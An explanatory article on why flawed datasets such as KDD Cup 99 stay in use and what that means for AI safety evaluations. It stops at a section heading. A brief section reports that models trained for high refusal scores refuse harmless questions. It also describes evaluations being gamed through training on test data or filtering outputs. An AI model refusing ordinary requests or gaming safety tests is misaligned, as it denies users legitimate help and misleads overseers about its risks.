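# Why Discredited Datasets Stay in Use, and What That Predicts for AI Safety Evaluations

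## What a benchmark is and when one counts as discredited

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items come from a dataset, a collection of examples that are usually labelled. Datasets contain mistakes, and researchers sometimes report one serious enough to undermine results based on the data. People often keep using the dataset anyway. The best documented case is KDD Cup 99, a set of network-connection records for testing intrusion detectors. Critics found fault with its source data in 2000, yet researchers still commonly used it two decades later. This pattern has begun to matter outside computer science because AI developers now use benchmarks to help judge whether a model is safe to release.

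### How a benchmark works

Suppose a mycologist photographs 100 wild mushrooms and writes "edible" or "poisonous" beside each one. The photographs are the items, and the mycologist's words are the labels. A program then classifies each photograph as edible or poisonous, and its score is the percentage of its answers that match the labels. Each answer is compared only with the label, so the program's answer is graded incorrectly whenever the label is wrong.

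Suppose the first published program scores 71. It becomes a baseline, an earlier method whose score researchers compare with that of their new method. Someone else's program reaches 78, and soon a web page called a leaderboard ranks all the programs by score. A company that releases its own program includes the score in its model report, the document a developer publishes with a model (also known as a model card or system card).

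People use the score on these 100 photographs as evidence of whether a program can tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones in general. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the metric is an exact match with the answer key, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Social scientists call such a phenomenon a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with height, which anyone can measure directly.

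Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures. A benchmark can lack it even if every label is correct. If every photograph shows the mushroom from above, but foragers need to see the gills, a program could score 100 and still call a poisonous mushroom edible. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

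An artefact damages validity in a way that is harder to notice. It is an accidental regularity in the data that lets a system score well without the intended ability. If the mycologist photographed the poisonous specimens on a laboratory bench and the edible ones in the grass, a program that had learned only to recognise benches would classify every photograph correctly.

### Discredited, as opposed to worn out or withdrawn

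A dataset is discredited when it has a published, specific defect serious enough to change the conclusions people draw from it. The defect must be published so that users could have known about it, and specific enough that anyone can check it. A suspicion that "these photographs look too easy" doesn't meet the second requirement, but a report that "all the poisonous specimens sit on a bench" does. The hardest requirement to apply is that the defect could change conclusions, and the hard cases below depend on it.

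People have other reasons to drop a benchmark, and these do different things to a score. Suppose the five best mushroom programs score 98, 97, 97, 96 and 95. The labels are fine. But with only 100 photographs, luck in the choice of items moves a score by a couple of points, so the order at the top means very little. This is saturation: leading systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn it into a number,

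$$S = e^{-R^2},$$

where $R$ is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the standard error of that gap. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of $n$ items as if it had $\sqrt{n}$. For the mushrooms, the gap is 3 points and the standard error about 8, so $R$ is roughly 0.37 and $S$ roughly 0.87. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in their study, 29 reached 0.7 or more, the range they count as high saturation. They also separate saturation from stagnation, in which the best systems bunch together well below the ceiling. Saturation on its own is no disgrace. If the benchmark was valid, it means that the programs can do the task.

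Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. If the mycologist posted the captioned photographs online and a developer's crawler collected them, a program trained on them may have memorized the answers, which would raise its score by an unknown amount. The first program was trained before the photographs went online, so its score of 71 is unaffected. Contamination therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, and the same benchmark can be sound for one model and worthless for another.

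An outdated benchmark still yields accurate scores, but for a skill that few people need any more. For example, foragers may now send short videos instead of photos. If the mycologist trespassed to take the pictures and the landowner has them taken down, using the data may be wrong for reasons unrelated to measurement, but the scores are as informative as before.

This definition partly overlaps with the criteria for deprecation, which is a public statement that people should no longer use a dataset or benchmark for a stated purpose. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven such criteria. High rates of labelling error fit the definition directly, and so does statistical bias. If 90 of the 100 mushrooms were poisonous, for example, a program that always answered "poisonous" would score 90. Saturation and obsolescence of the task are also on the list,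 but a benchmark can rightly be retired for either reason without being discredited. Contamination fits the definition once somebody shows that it reaches the models being compared.

Their remaining criteria, invalidated assumptions and semantic drift, are more awkward because the data was sound on release, and knowledge or usage changed later. For example, toxicologists might find a slow poison in a mushroom that people have eaten for centuries. The mycologist made no mistake, but the benchmark now rewards a dangerous answer. The definition covers this case because it applies no matter when a defect arose, and that seems right. It also covers a benchmark that measured the wrong thing from the start, which is missing from the seven criteria. San Joaquin and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive.

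### Hard cases

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has been the standard test of image recognition for over a decade. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. They found 2,916 wrong labels, about 6% of the test set. Removing these errors barely changed the ranking of 34 classifiers.

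These results do not discredit ImageNet as a test of whether one classifier beats another, but a 6% label error rate is plainly too high for claims about absolute accuracy once systems differ by a point or two. The ranking is also less secure than it looks. Suppose six of the 100 mushroom labels are wrong. Program A gets 84 of the 94 correctly labeled mushrooms right and repeats all six wrong labels, so it scores 90. Program B gets 88 of the 94 right and also names the other six mushrooms correctly, but these count as mistakes, so it scores 88. With the labels corrected, A scores 84 and B scores 94.

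This requires a program that has learned the labeller's habits, and Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such learning. On only the images whose labels they could correct, the top classifier of the 34 fell to 29th place and the bottom one rose to first. ImageNet's ranking holds because such images make up only 2.9% of the whole, by their count. If they made up around 9%, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

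Later estimates of ImageNet's error rate are higher, partly because researchers count errors differently. An expert review in the same 2021 paper put the rate near 20%, but much of that came from images that show several labelled objects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents a full relabelling and puts the share of incorrect labels at about 12%. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gets 11.1% from the same relabelling after excluding images on which the annotators were unsure. The relabelling is an example of a corrected release, which is a repaired version of a flawed dataset, issued by its makers or by other people.

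Guo's paper also describes a defect that matters for one claim and hardly at all for another. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of images that an earlier model could not classify. About half of them come from ImageNet, and 32% of that half have no correct label among the accepted answers. When the labels on that half are strictly corrected, the ten best models move by at most two places in the ranking. Corrections have a larger effect on a claim about robustness, which concerns whether models do better or worse on hard images than their ordinary accuracy would predict. On the whole benchmark, a group of 22 models goes from 3.7 points worse than predicted to 2.1 points better. This reversal deserves some caution, because many of the corrections came from two AI judges. On the half that people had relabelled, the models still did worse than predicted, though by less than before.

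The same thing happens even when every label is correct. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the program must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased program might pick John, but so might an unbiased one that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares 53 models on 56 benchmarks and finds that rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Such correlations cannot establish what a test measures, particularly when "bias" may cover several different things, but they are a good reason to doubt BBQ accuracy as evidence about bias. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report.

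So "discredited" always needs a "for what". When the word stands alone, it refers to the conclusion that users of the dataset ordinarily draw.

This also helps with teaching, because an instructor who hands students a flawed dataset to practise loading files and training a classifier draws no conclusion that depends on the data being sound. A student who cites the resulting 99% score in a thesis as proof that the method works does draw one. Continued use is legitimate when the user's conclusion holds despite the published defect, or when the dataset is itself the object of study. It is illegitimate when the user draws the conclusion that the defect undermines, without repairing the data or showing that the result holds anyway. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish the two. San Joaquin and colleagues allow legitimate use even after a full deprecation, for archiving, research on benchmarks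 and legal investigations.

### Safety evaluations, and two ways to be wrong

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines safety evaluations as empirical assessments of whether an AI system has dangerous properties. They are usually divided into dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations, a distinction from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harm, for example in biology or hacking. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it is honest or refuses harmful requests. A model can pass one and fail the other. For example, it may know how to break into a power grid but reliably decline to explain it.

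In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a high score suggests a more dangerous model, so a defect that lowers scores makes a model look safer than it is. For example, if a virology test has a faulty answer key, a model that knows virology loses marks for correct answers. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a check of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, which found errors in 6.49% of questions overall but in 57% of the virology questions examined. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is.

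In an alignment evaluation, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test data can end up in training by accident, or that a developer might deliberately train on it to pass an audit, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. In both cases the model learns to pass the test, so its score no longer indicates its risk.

False reassurance is the more obvious danger, because a developer may release a model that it would otherwise have held back. This can happen even when the test items have no faults. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, points out that a developer can improve a model's safety score by filtering its outputs without changing its underlying capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that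 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which treat a trivial lapse and a catastrophic one alike. Even a sound test gives limited reassurance, because current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

False alarms also do harm. Shevlane and colleagues want sufficiently worrying results to delay or pause a training run, and to count against deployment. If a model got such a result only because it had memorised the test's answers, the developer has held back a useful model without good reason, and may trust the next alarm less. A test that rewards only caution can also make models less useful. In the data of Desai and colleagues, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer who trains for a high refusal score can end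 up with a model that will not answer ordinary questions. Policymakers face a similar choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence dilemma.

Publishing a defect is not always enough to retire a dataset. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, most researchers still use ImageNet's original labels from 2012, after years of reports about its errors. Some of that use is legitimate by the standard above, since the rankings mostly hold. Datasets whose published flaws overturn the conclusions people use them to reach are more telling cases. Does publishing such a flaw end a dataset's use, and if not, why not?

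## How the KDD Cup 99 data stayed in use after its flaws were published

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network, or a single machine, and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Such systems search for unauthorised use, anomalous behaviour, and attempts to deny people access to machines or services (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999, *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends*). A signature detector compares traffic with a list of known attacks, so it misses any attack not on the list. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. In principle it can catch a new attack, but it also raises a false alarm whenever a legitimate user does something new.

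Testing an intrusion detector requires recorded traffic with the attacks labeled, and very little of it exists. Real traffic contains passwords and private email. *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) explains that public recordings therefore leave out the contents of messages, which include much of what an anomaly detector needs. Labeling the attacks is also hard, because nobody knows the intention behind every connection on a real network, and *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) notes that if anyone did, research on detectors would be unnecessary.

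### The simulated air base

In 1998 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted to compare several detectors it was funding. It sponsored a test by Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, which generated its own traffic because data was scarce. The laboratory could share this artificial traffic widely because it contained no secrets. The laboratory also knew which packets (the small units in which networks carry data) belonged to attacks, because it had launched the attacks itself.

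*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how the laboratory built an isolated network in two halves, one representing the inside of the fictional Eyrie Air Force Base and the other the internet outside. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to distant machines. People did anything too complicated to script. The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against three Unix machines and a router. The program tcpdump recorded the packets passing between the two halves, and staff labelled every packet of each attack, partly with software and partly by hand. This produced seven weeks of training data and two weeks of test data.

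The attacks fell into four categories. A denial-of-service attack overloads or crashes a machine so that others can't use it. A probe scans a network for weak points. In a remote-to-local attack, someone without an account on a machine gains access to it over a network, and in a user-to-root attack, someone with an ordinary account gains administrator access.

Six research groups ran their detectors on the test weeks. The best detectors found more than 60% of the probes and user-to-root attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day. In the other two categories, they found about 80% of the attacks that had also appeared in training but less than 25% of the new ones. The laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999 with a Windows machine among the targets and many more new or disguised attacks. The best system in each category again did much worse on new attacks, detecting 19% of them on average,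 compared with 72% of the old ones.

The laboratory also let other researchers download the recordings, and more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 set by the time Lippmann and colleagues wrote.

### From packets to rows in a table

The KDD Cup is a yearly competition held by the International Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD). According to *A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* (Özgür and Erdem, 2016), the researchers Lee and Stolfo had taken part in the DARPA evaluation and gave the 1999 contest their processed version of the data. Despite its name, KDD Cup 99 comes from the 1998 DARPA recordings.

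The processing turned packets into connection records. Each record summarises one exchange between two addresses as a row of 41 values, plus a label that is either "normal" or the name of an attack. Some values describe the connection itself, such as its duration. Others count recent connections to the same machine or service, and a third group covers suspicious content, such as failed logins. A dataset catalogue by FKIE-CAD, a German cyber-security research group, prints some sample rows. One describes an email connection, labelled "normal", that lasted a second and carried 2,633 bytes one way and 331 the other. Several consecutive rows describe web connections that carried no data and are labelled "neptune", a denial-of-service attack that floods a machine with requests to connect. These rows are almost identical apart from the running counts. Because the counts cover a limited window,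 they level off during a long flood, after which whole rows can repeat exactly.

The training file has 4,898,431 records and the test file has 311,029. The training data includes 24 attack types, and another 14 appear only in the test data. The contest drew 24 entrants. It also allowed people with no experience with network traffic to publish on intrusion detection, since they only needed to know how to train a classifier on a table.

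### McHugh's objections

John McHugh of Carnegie Mellon University published the first detailed critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, in November 2000. He granted that the evaluation was the only large-scale attempt to compare detectors objectively. He concentrated on the 1998 network recordings, the source of KDD Cup 99, and relied mostly on what the laboratory had published. He therefore often argued that the laboratory had not shown something to be true, without showing that it was false.

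McHugh considered his criticism of the background traffic crucial. Detectors raise false alarms on background traffic, and the evaluation judged them largely by how many they raised. The laboratory claimed that its simulated traffic resembled that of Air Force bases, but it published few statistics to support this and did not show that a detector would raise similar false alarms on real and simulated traffic. McHugh also doubted that the traffic was messy enough. Real networks carry a good deal of "crud", meaning legitimate but odd packets, often from badly written software. Some of it comes in floods that nobody can distinguish from an attack. He found no sign that the laboratory had included any crud. These criticisms also apply to KDD Cup 99, because its normal records summarise the same background traffic.

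*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, a conference paper by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (October 2000), gives the evaluators' side. It lists ten ways in which their traffic resembled that of one real base, including the number of connections per day, the hours people worked and how often users mistyped their passwords. The evaluators also set the frequency of certain words so that the false-alarm rate would be about the same as that of ASIM, a detector the Air Force was already using. This is a better answer than McHugh had found in print, but it calibrates the traffic for one detector that looks for keywords, and anomaly detectors react to quite different properties. The evaluators warned that their false-alarm rates might not hold at any real site, and they planned to check them on live traffic.

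McHugh also thought the network's traffic was suspiciously light. He calculated average rates of between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for four training days, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Lippmann and colleagues report 411 megabytes a day for the 1999 test bed, or about 38 kilobits per second. They agree that this is low for a large commercial or academic site, but say that it matches the Air Force data from 1998 and kept the files small enough to send over the internet. *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) lists the unrealistic workload among the problems that KDD Cup 99 inherited. The light traffic probably makes detection easier, because a flood of connections stands out more on a quiet network.

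The mix of attacks was also wrong. The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 34 remote-to-local attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks and 64 probes, although probes were by far the most common kind in practice. KDD Cup 99 distorts the mix further because it counts connections instead of attacks, and a single flood makes a huge number of connections. Özgür and Erdem report that denial of service accounts for 79% of the training records. User-to-root attacks, which are among the most harmful, make up only 52 of the almost 4.9 million records.

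Nearly all the 1998 attacks hit a handful of machines. A contestant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh accused nobody of doing so. This trick does not work on KDD Cup 99, because its rows contain no addresses. But the network's layout affected the data in another way. The network was "flat", without the internal divisions or firewalls of a real base, and the evaluators conceded that it was not representative. On a flat network, the laboratory could not directly carry out a "smurf" attack, in which an attacker tricks many machines into replying to one victim at once. Smurf is nonetheless the most common label in KDD Cup 99. Tavallaee and colleagues cite an earlier study that divided the data into ten equal slices and found that four contained only smurf.

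McHugh had two complaints about the labels. The first was that the four categories describe what an attacker wants, whereas a detector sees only traffic, and the traffic from different denial-of-service attacks has almost nothing in common. Tavallaee and colleagues set this aside because most anomaly detectors only separate attacks from normal traffic, yet 49 of the articles in Özgür and Erdem's review report results by category. The second complaint was that the laboratory never defined an attack. Asking a machine whether it offers a service is ordinary until someone asks thousands of machines, so somebody has to set a threshold. Without one, a detector can lose marks for ignoring a short scan that many administrators would also ignore. KDD Cup 99 inherits the labels, so it has this problem too.

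McHugh also asked which unit the percentages were based on. A detector may make one decision per packet, per connection or per group of connections, and its false-alarm rate depends on which of these is counted. In KDD Cup 99, everyone classifies connection records, so scores are comparable, but a related problem remains, which McHugh took from work by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson. Suppose a detector makes a million decisions a day, of which 20 involve a real intrusion. If it catches all 20 and has a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so hardly anyone will trust it.

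KDD Cup 99 hides this problem because about 80% of its records are attacks. Tavallaee and colleagues give a 98% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate as typical of published claims. On the KDD test file, a detector with those rates would raise about 245,000 correct alarms and 600 false ones, so only one alarm in 400 would be false. On McHugh's network, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

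Some of his objections apply to the evaluation rather than the data. He criticised the laboratory for comparing its contestants with a weak imitation of a commercial product, and for plotting false alarms per day, a measure that depends on the volume of traffic as well as the quality of the detector. He also noted that nobody had reported checking whether tcpdump had missed packets, though he thought missed packets unlikely at such low traffic rates. Lippmann and colleagues answer that tcpdump never reported a dropped packet in the 1999 evaluation.

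McHugh accepted the finding that detectors miss new attacks, which barely depends on the background traffic, though he thought the laboratory could have reached it with much less work. In his view, the false-alarm results deserved little weight until someone validated the background traffic.

### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan, of the Florida Institute of Technology, tested McHugh's suspicion by writing a detector that should have been too crude to work. It reads a single byte in the first packet of each incoming connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards it raises an alarm, at most once a minute, when the byte has a value that did not occur in training.

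Mahoney and Chan ran the detector on the 1999 recordings. The best version, which reads the third byte of the sender's address, found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the official evaluation had found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server and ran the detector again.

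| Byte examined | Simulated traffic: attacks found / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Time to live | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |

The addresses gave the attacks away because the simulated base had so few visitors. In two weeks of attack-free training traffic, only 29 different outside addresses opened connections to it, so a new address probably belonged to an attacker. The university server had 24,924 in a longer sample, and new ones kept arriving, as is normal for a public web server. Once the training data included real visitors, every value of the third byte had already occurred, so the detector never raised an alarm.

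The time-to-live value is a better example of an artefact, because it has nothing to do with how attackers behave. It is a counter that each router lowers by one, so that lost packets eventually expire. Hostile packets often had a value one lower than background packets, probably because the laboratory had generated the two on different physical machines. Tavallaee and colleagues summarise the finding as 126 and 253 occurring only in hostile traffic, while most background packets had 127 or 254. Brugger later wrote that all malicious packets had the values found only in hostile traffic, but this is too strong, because the one-byte detector found only 24 of the 177 attacks using the time-to-live value.

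The background traffic was also far too tidy. Its web requests came from five versions of one browser family, compared with 807 programs on the real server, and it had none of the malformed packets whose absence McHugh had noted. Mahoney and Chan compared it with traffic collected about three years later from a single server behind a firewall, so the size of these gaps may not be typical. But the detector's collapse requires little more than a server that gets new visitors, as almost all real servers do.

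Researchers disagree about whether these artefacts also undermine KDD Cup 99. Brugger thought that they discredited it by extension. Tavallaee and colleagues replied that none of the 41 features is related to the weaknesses that Mahoney and Chan found. They seem to be right on this point, because the rows contain neither addresses nor time-to-live values, so no classifier can exploit them. But this rules out only the known artefacts. The normal records still describe the overly regular behaviour of the same scripts, and nobody had shown that this regularity doesn't affect the counts and durations in the rows.

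### Three-quarters of the records are copies

KDD Cup 99 also has a defect of its own, in that most of its records are duplicates. Tavallaee and colleagues discarded two invalid test records and then removed every repeated row. The training file shrank by 78.05%, from 4,898,431 records to 1,074,992, and the test file by 75.15%, from 311,027 to 77,289. Most of the repeated records were attacks. In the training file, 93% of the attack records were redundant, compared with 16% of the normal ones.

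Suppose a test has 100 records, of which 76 are copies of one attack and 24 are all different. Detector A recognises the copied attack and 12 of the other records, so it scores 88%. Without the duplicates, 25 records remain and A gets 13 of them right, which is 52%. Detector B misses the copied attack but gets all 24 of the others right, so it scores 24% on the original test and 96% on the cleaned one. The duplicates inflate A's score and rank it above B, even though B is the better detector.

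Tavallaee and colleagues tested seven methods on the original KDD Cup 99 test file. One of them, a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), scored only 65% because it misclassified one very common record. They then built a cleaned test file, in which that record appears once and difficult records make up a larger share. The support vector machine was the only method that scored higher on the cleaned file.

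The duplicates are hard to justify, even though real floods do consist of near-identical connections. An administrator needs to hear about a flood only once, so classifying a hundred thousand of its connections correctly is no more useful than classifying ten. Tavallaee and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that floods are easy to detect by other means. Rare attacks, by contrast, barely affect the score. The test file has 245 user-to-root records by Özgür and Erdem's figures, so a detector that misses all of them loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

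The test was also too easy. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven common learning methods, with default settings, on three random samples of 50,000 records each. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled the same 98% of the training file and 87% of the test file, so new methods were competing within a narrow range of high scores. Removing the duplicates doesn't fix this, because all 21 still correctly labelled the same 83% of the distinct test records.

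Many researchers made the task even easier by not using the test file. Of the 149 articles that Özgür and Erdem reviewed, 113 tested on records drawn from the training file, and only 38 used the real test file. Most of the training file consists of repeats, so a random split puts identical rows in both the training and test sets, and a classifier can score well by memorizing them. Skipping the test file also leaves out the 14 attack types that appear only there, which were meant to test whether a detector could recognize new attacks.

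### Use after the criticism

Researchers kept using the data after these flaws were published. The earliest count is in a 2009 survey by Tsai and colleagues, which Özgür and Erdem summarise. It covered 55 articles from 2000 to 2007 on machine learning for intrusion detection, and nearly 60% of them used KDD Cup 99. Almost all of that period came after McHugh's article. The survey chose its articles by subject, not by dataset, so the percentage indicates how common KDD Cup 99 was in this research, though the sample is small.

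In September 2007, Brugger wrote in KDnuggets, a newsletter for data-mining researchers, that several people in network security had told him they would reject any paper based solely on the DARPA data. He had met this attitude himself when he submitted results from testing the signature detector Snort on the data to security conferences. One reviewer told him that the paper might have had some value five years earlier. Data-mining researchers, however, were still publishing results on KDD Cup 99 in respectable journals, and he named five recent examples. He asked all researchers to stop using the dataset and the websites that hosted it to post a warning. He also asked reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone.

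At a 2009 symposium, Tavallaee and colleagues still called KDD Cup 99 the most widely used dataset for testing anomaly detectors. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues), presented at the same symposium, reported that the 1999 DARPA recordings were also widely used despite their known artefacts.

Özgür and Erdem then counted journal articles from 2010 to 2015. They found 149 in 65 journals that appear in two large citation indexes:

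| Year | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 14 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 46 |

They left out conference papers and journals outside the two indexes, and estimated that including them would triple the total. Of the 149 articles, 133 used KDD Cup 99 itself and 23 used NSL-KDD, the cleaned version that Tavallaee and colleagues released in 2009. Some used both.

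Özgür and Erdem's review shows that editors and reviewers at dozens of indexed journals were still accepting work that used KDD Cup 99 or its offshoot 15 years after McHugh's critique and eight years after Brugger's letter, and in growing numbers. Six years after its release, the repaired version had done little to displace the original. Because the review selected articles for using these datasets, 133 out of 149 is not KDD Cup 99's share of intrusion detection research and can't be compared with the earlier 60%. The yearly counts could also have risen simply because researchers published more articles of every kind. The count ends in 2015, so it doesn't show how common the data is today.

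Some of this use was legitimate. Of the 149 articles, 23 were not presented as studies of intrusion detection, and some of these used KDD Cup 99 as a large table for testing methods of selecting features or handling streams of data. The flaws hardly matter when such a study measures how fast an algorithm processes five million rows, though the duplicates still distort any accuracy it reports. But the other 126 articles were presented as intrusion detection studies, and articles in the review reported detection rate more often than any other measure.

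### The reasons users gave

Researchers who kept using the data often knew about the criticism, and the reason they gave most often was that they had nothing better. Mahoney and Chan kept using the DARPA recordings after exposing their artefacts because the recordings were still the largest public benchmark and privacy concerns kept real traffic out of reach. They also argued that it mattered little that the attacks were out of date, because an anomaly detector is given no information about attacks in advance, so an old attack tests it about as well as a recent one. This is reasonable for the attacks, but normal traffic also becomes outdated. To address the flaws they had found, Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic and checked whether each detection still made sense.

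Tavallaee and colleagues gave the same reason for their repaired version. They admitted that it kept some of the problems McHugh had described and might not represent real networks, but thought it could still help researchers compare methods, given the lack of public data. Saying that one method beats another is a weaker claim than saying that a detector works, and it can hold even if flaws distort the scores, as long as they don't change the ranking. Their own results with the support vector machine show that the flaws in the original file did change the ranking.

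Even Brugger, the harshest of these critics, concluded from his tests with Snort that the DARPA recordings could still show whether a signature detector recognised the attacks it was supposed to know, though he considered any result about false alarms meaningless. This fits McHugh's view that the attacks were more trustworthy than the background traffic. Trustworthy attacks are of little help to anomaly detectors, which have to learn what is normal from the background traffic.

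KDD Cup 99 was also convenient. Özgür and Erdem say that turning raw data into useful features is normally the most important step in machine learning, and that KDD Cup 99 comes with this step already done. Most articles could also compare their results with those of the contest's winner. Being able to compare results is a large part of why flawed datasets in general stay in use, but here the results were often not comparable. Researchers drew their own samples of very different sizes, the ten smallest training sets had between 200 and 1,000 records, and 78 of the 149 articles did not report what software they used.

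Özgür and Erdem describe the shortcomings of KDD Cup 99 as well documented and cite McHugh and Brugger. They end with a checklist for future researchers, which recommends stating sample sizes, naming the software and reporting results for either 5 or 23 classes. The checklist does not recommend using different data or removing the duplicates.

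## Replacement datasets for intrusion detection and the errors they brought

Researchers who kept using KDD Cup 99 usually said that they had nothing better, so a better dataset ought to have ended its use. A better dataset can be a repair, which keeps the source data but corrects or removes faulty records, or a replacement, which uses newly collected data. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, for example, replaced SWE-bench Verified. NSL-KDD, released in 2009, is a repair of KDD Cup 99, while CIC-IDS2017 is a replacement for the original and other ageing datasets. Ali Ghorbani of the University of New Brunswick in Canada co-wrote the papers that introduced both. Most users of KDD Cup 99 ignored NSL-KDD. CIC-IDS2017 became a standard benchmark, but several years passed before anyone published a thorough check of its records.

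### What NSL-KDD repaired

Besides removing the duplicate records, Tavallaee and colleagues made the test harder. They sorted the remaining records into five groups by how many of their 21 trained classifiers had labelled them correctly. They then kept roughly a fraction $1-p$ of each group, where $p$ was the group's share of the records. They therefore kept all 407 records in the hardest training group, but cut the easiest from 1,008,297 records to 62,557. In the test file, the share of records that all 21 classifiers labelled correctly fell from 83% to 47%.

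NSL-KDD over-represents records that the 21 classifiers misclassified. This spreads out the scores, which makes it easier to see a difference between two methods. But the selection depends on the seven learning methods behind those classifiers, so a new method may beat one of the seven partly because the test favors records they got wrong. No network produces this mixture of records, so an accuracy of 80% on NSL-KDD is not an estimate of accuracy anywhere else.

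Filtering the records could not fix flaws in the original recordings, and Tavallaee and colleagues conceded that some of the problems McHugh had identified remained. The problems of his that they describe include unvalidated background traffic and the lack of a definition of an attack. They still recommended NSL-KDD, partly because public data was scarce and because the new files, with 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, are small enough to use whole. If every paper used the whole files, their results would be comparable.

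Fraunhofer FKIE, in its dataset catalogue COMIDDS, now advises using NSL-KDD "with reservations, if at all", because of the dataset's age and other potential flaws. The official download is no longer available, and COMIDDS links to an unofficial copy on an individual's GitHub page.

### How packets become flow records

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick justifies its new dataset, on the page *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*, by reporting that most of eleven earlier ones were "out of date and unreliable". The institute built a network of 14 ordinary machines and 4 attacking ones and recorded its traffic for five days in July 2017. Programs imitated normal activity using profiles drawn from the traffic of 25 real users. The attacks included password guessing, denial of service, web attacks and a botnet. The institute then made a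 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with Canada's Communications Security Establishment.

Users can download either the raw packets or a ready-made table of flows. A flow summarizes one exchange between two machines, much like a connection record in KDD Cup 99. To fetch a web page, for example, a laptop sends the server a packet with a SYN flag to request a connection, and the server replies with a SYN-ACK. The data follows. When the server has nothing more to send, it sends a packet with a FIN flag. The laptop acknowledges this and sends its own FIN, and the connection then closes. If something goes wrong, either side can end the connection abruptly with an RST (reset) packet.

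The institute's program CICFlowMeter groups these packets into flows and turns each flow into one row of a table. Packets belong to the same flow if they have the same two addresses, the same two port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and the same protocol. A flow ends when the connection closes or after 120 seconds. The program treats the machine that sent the first packet as the source, and computes about 80 values for each flow, such as its duration, the number of packets in each direction and the average gap between packets. The makers then labelled each flow as normal or as a type of attack, based on its source, destination and time.

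### Where the errors came in

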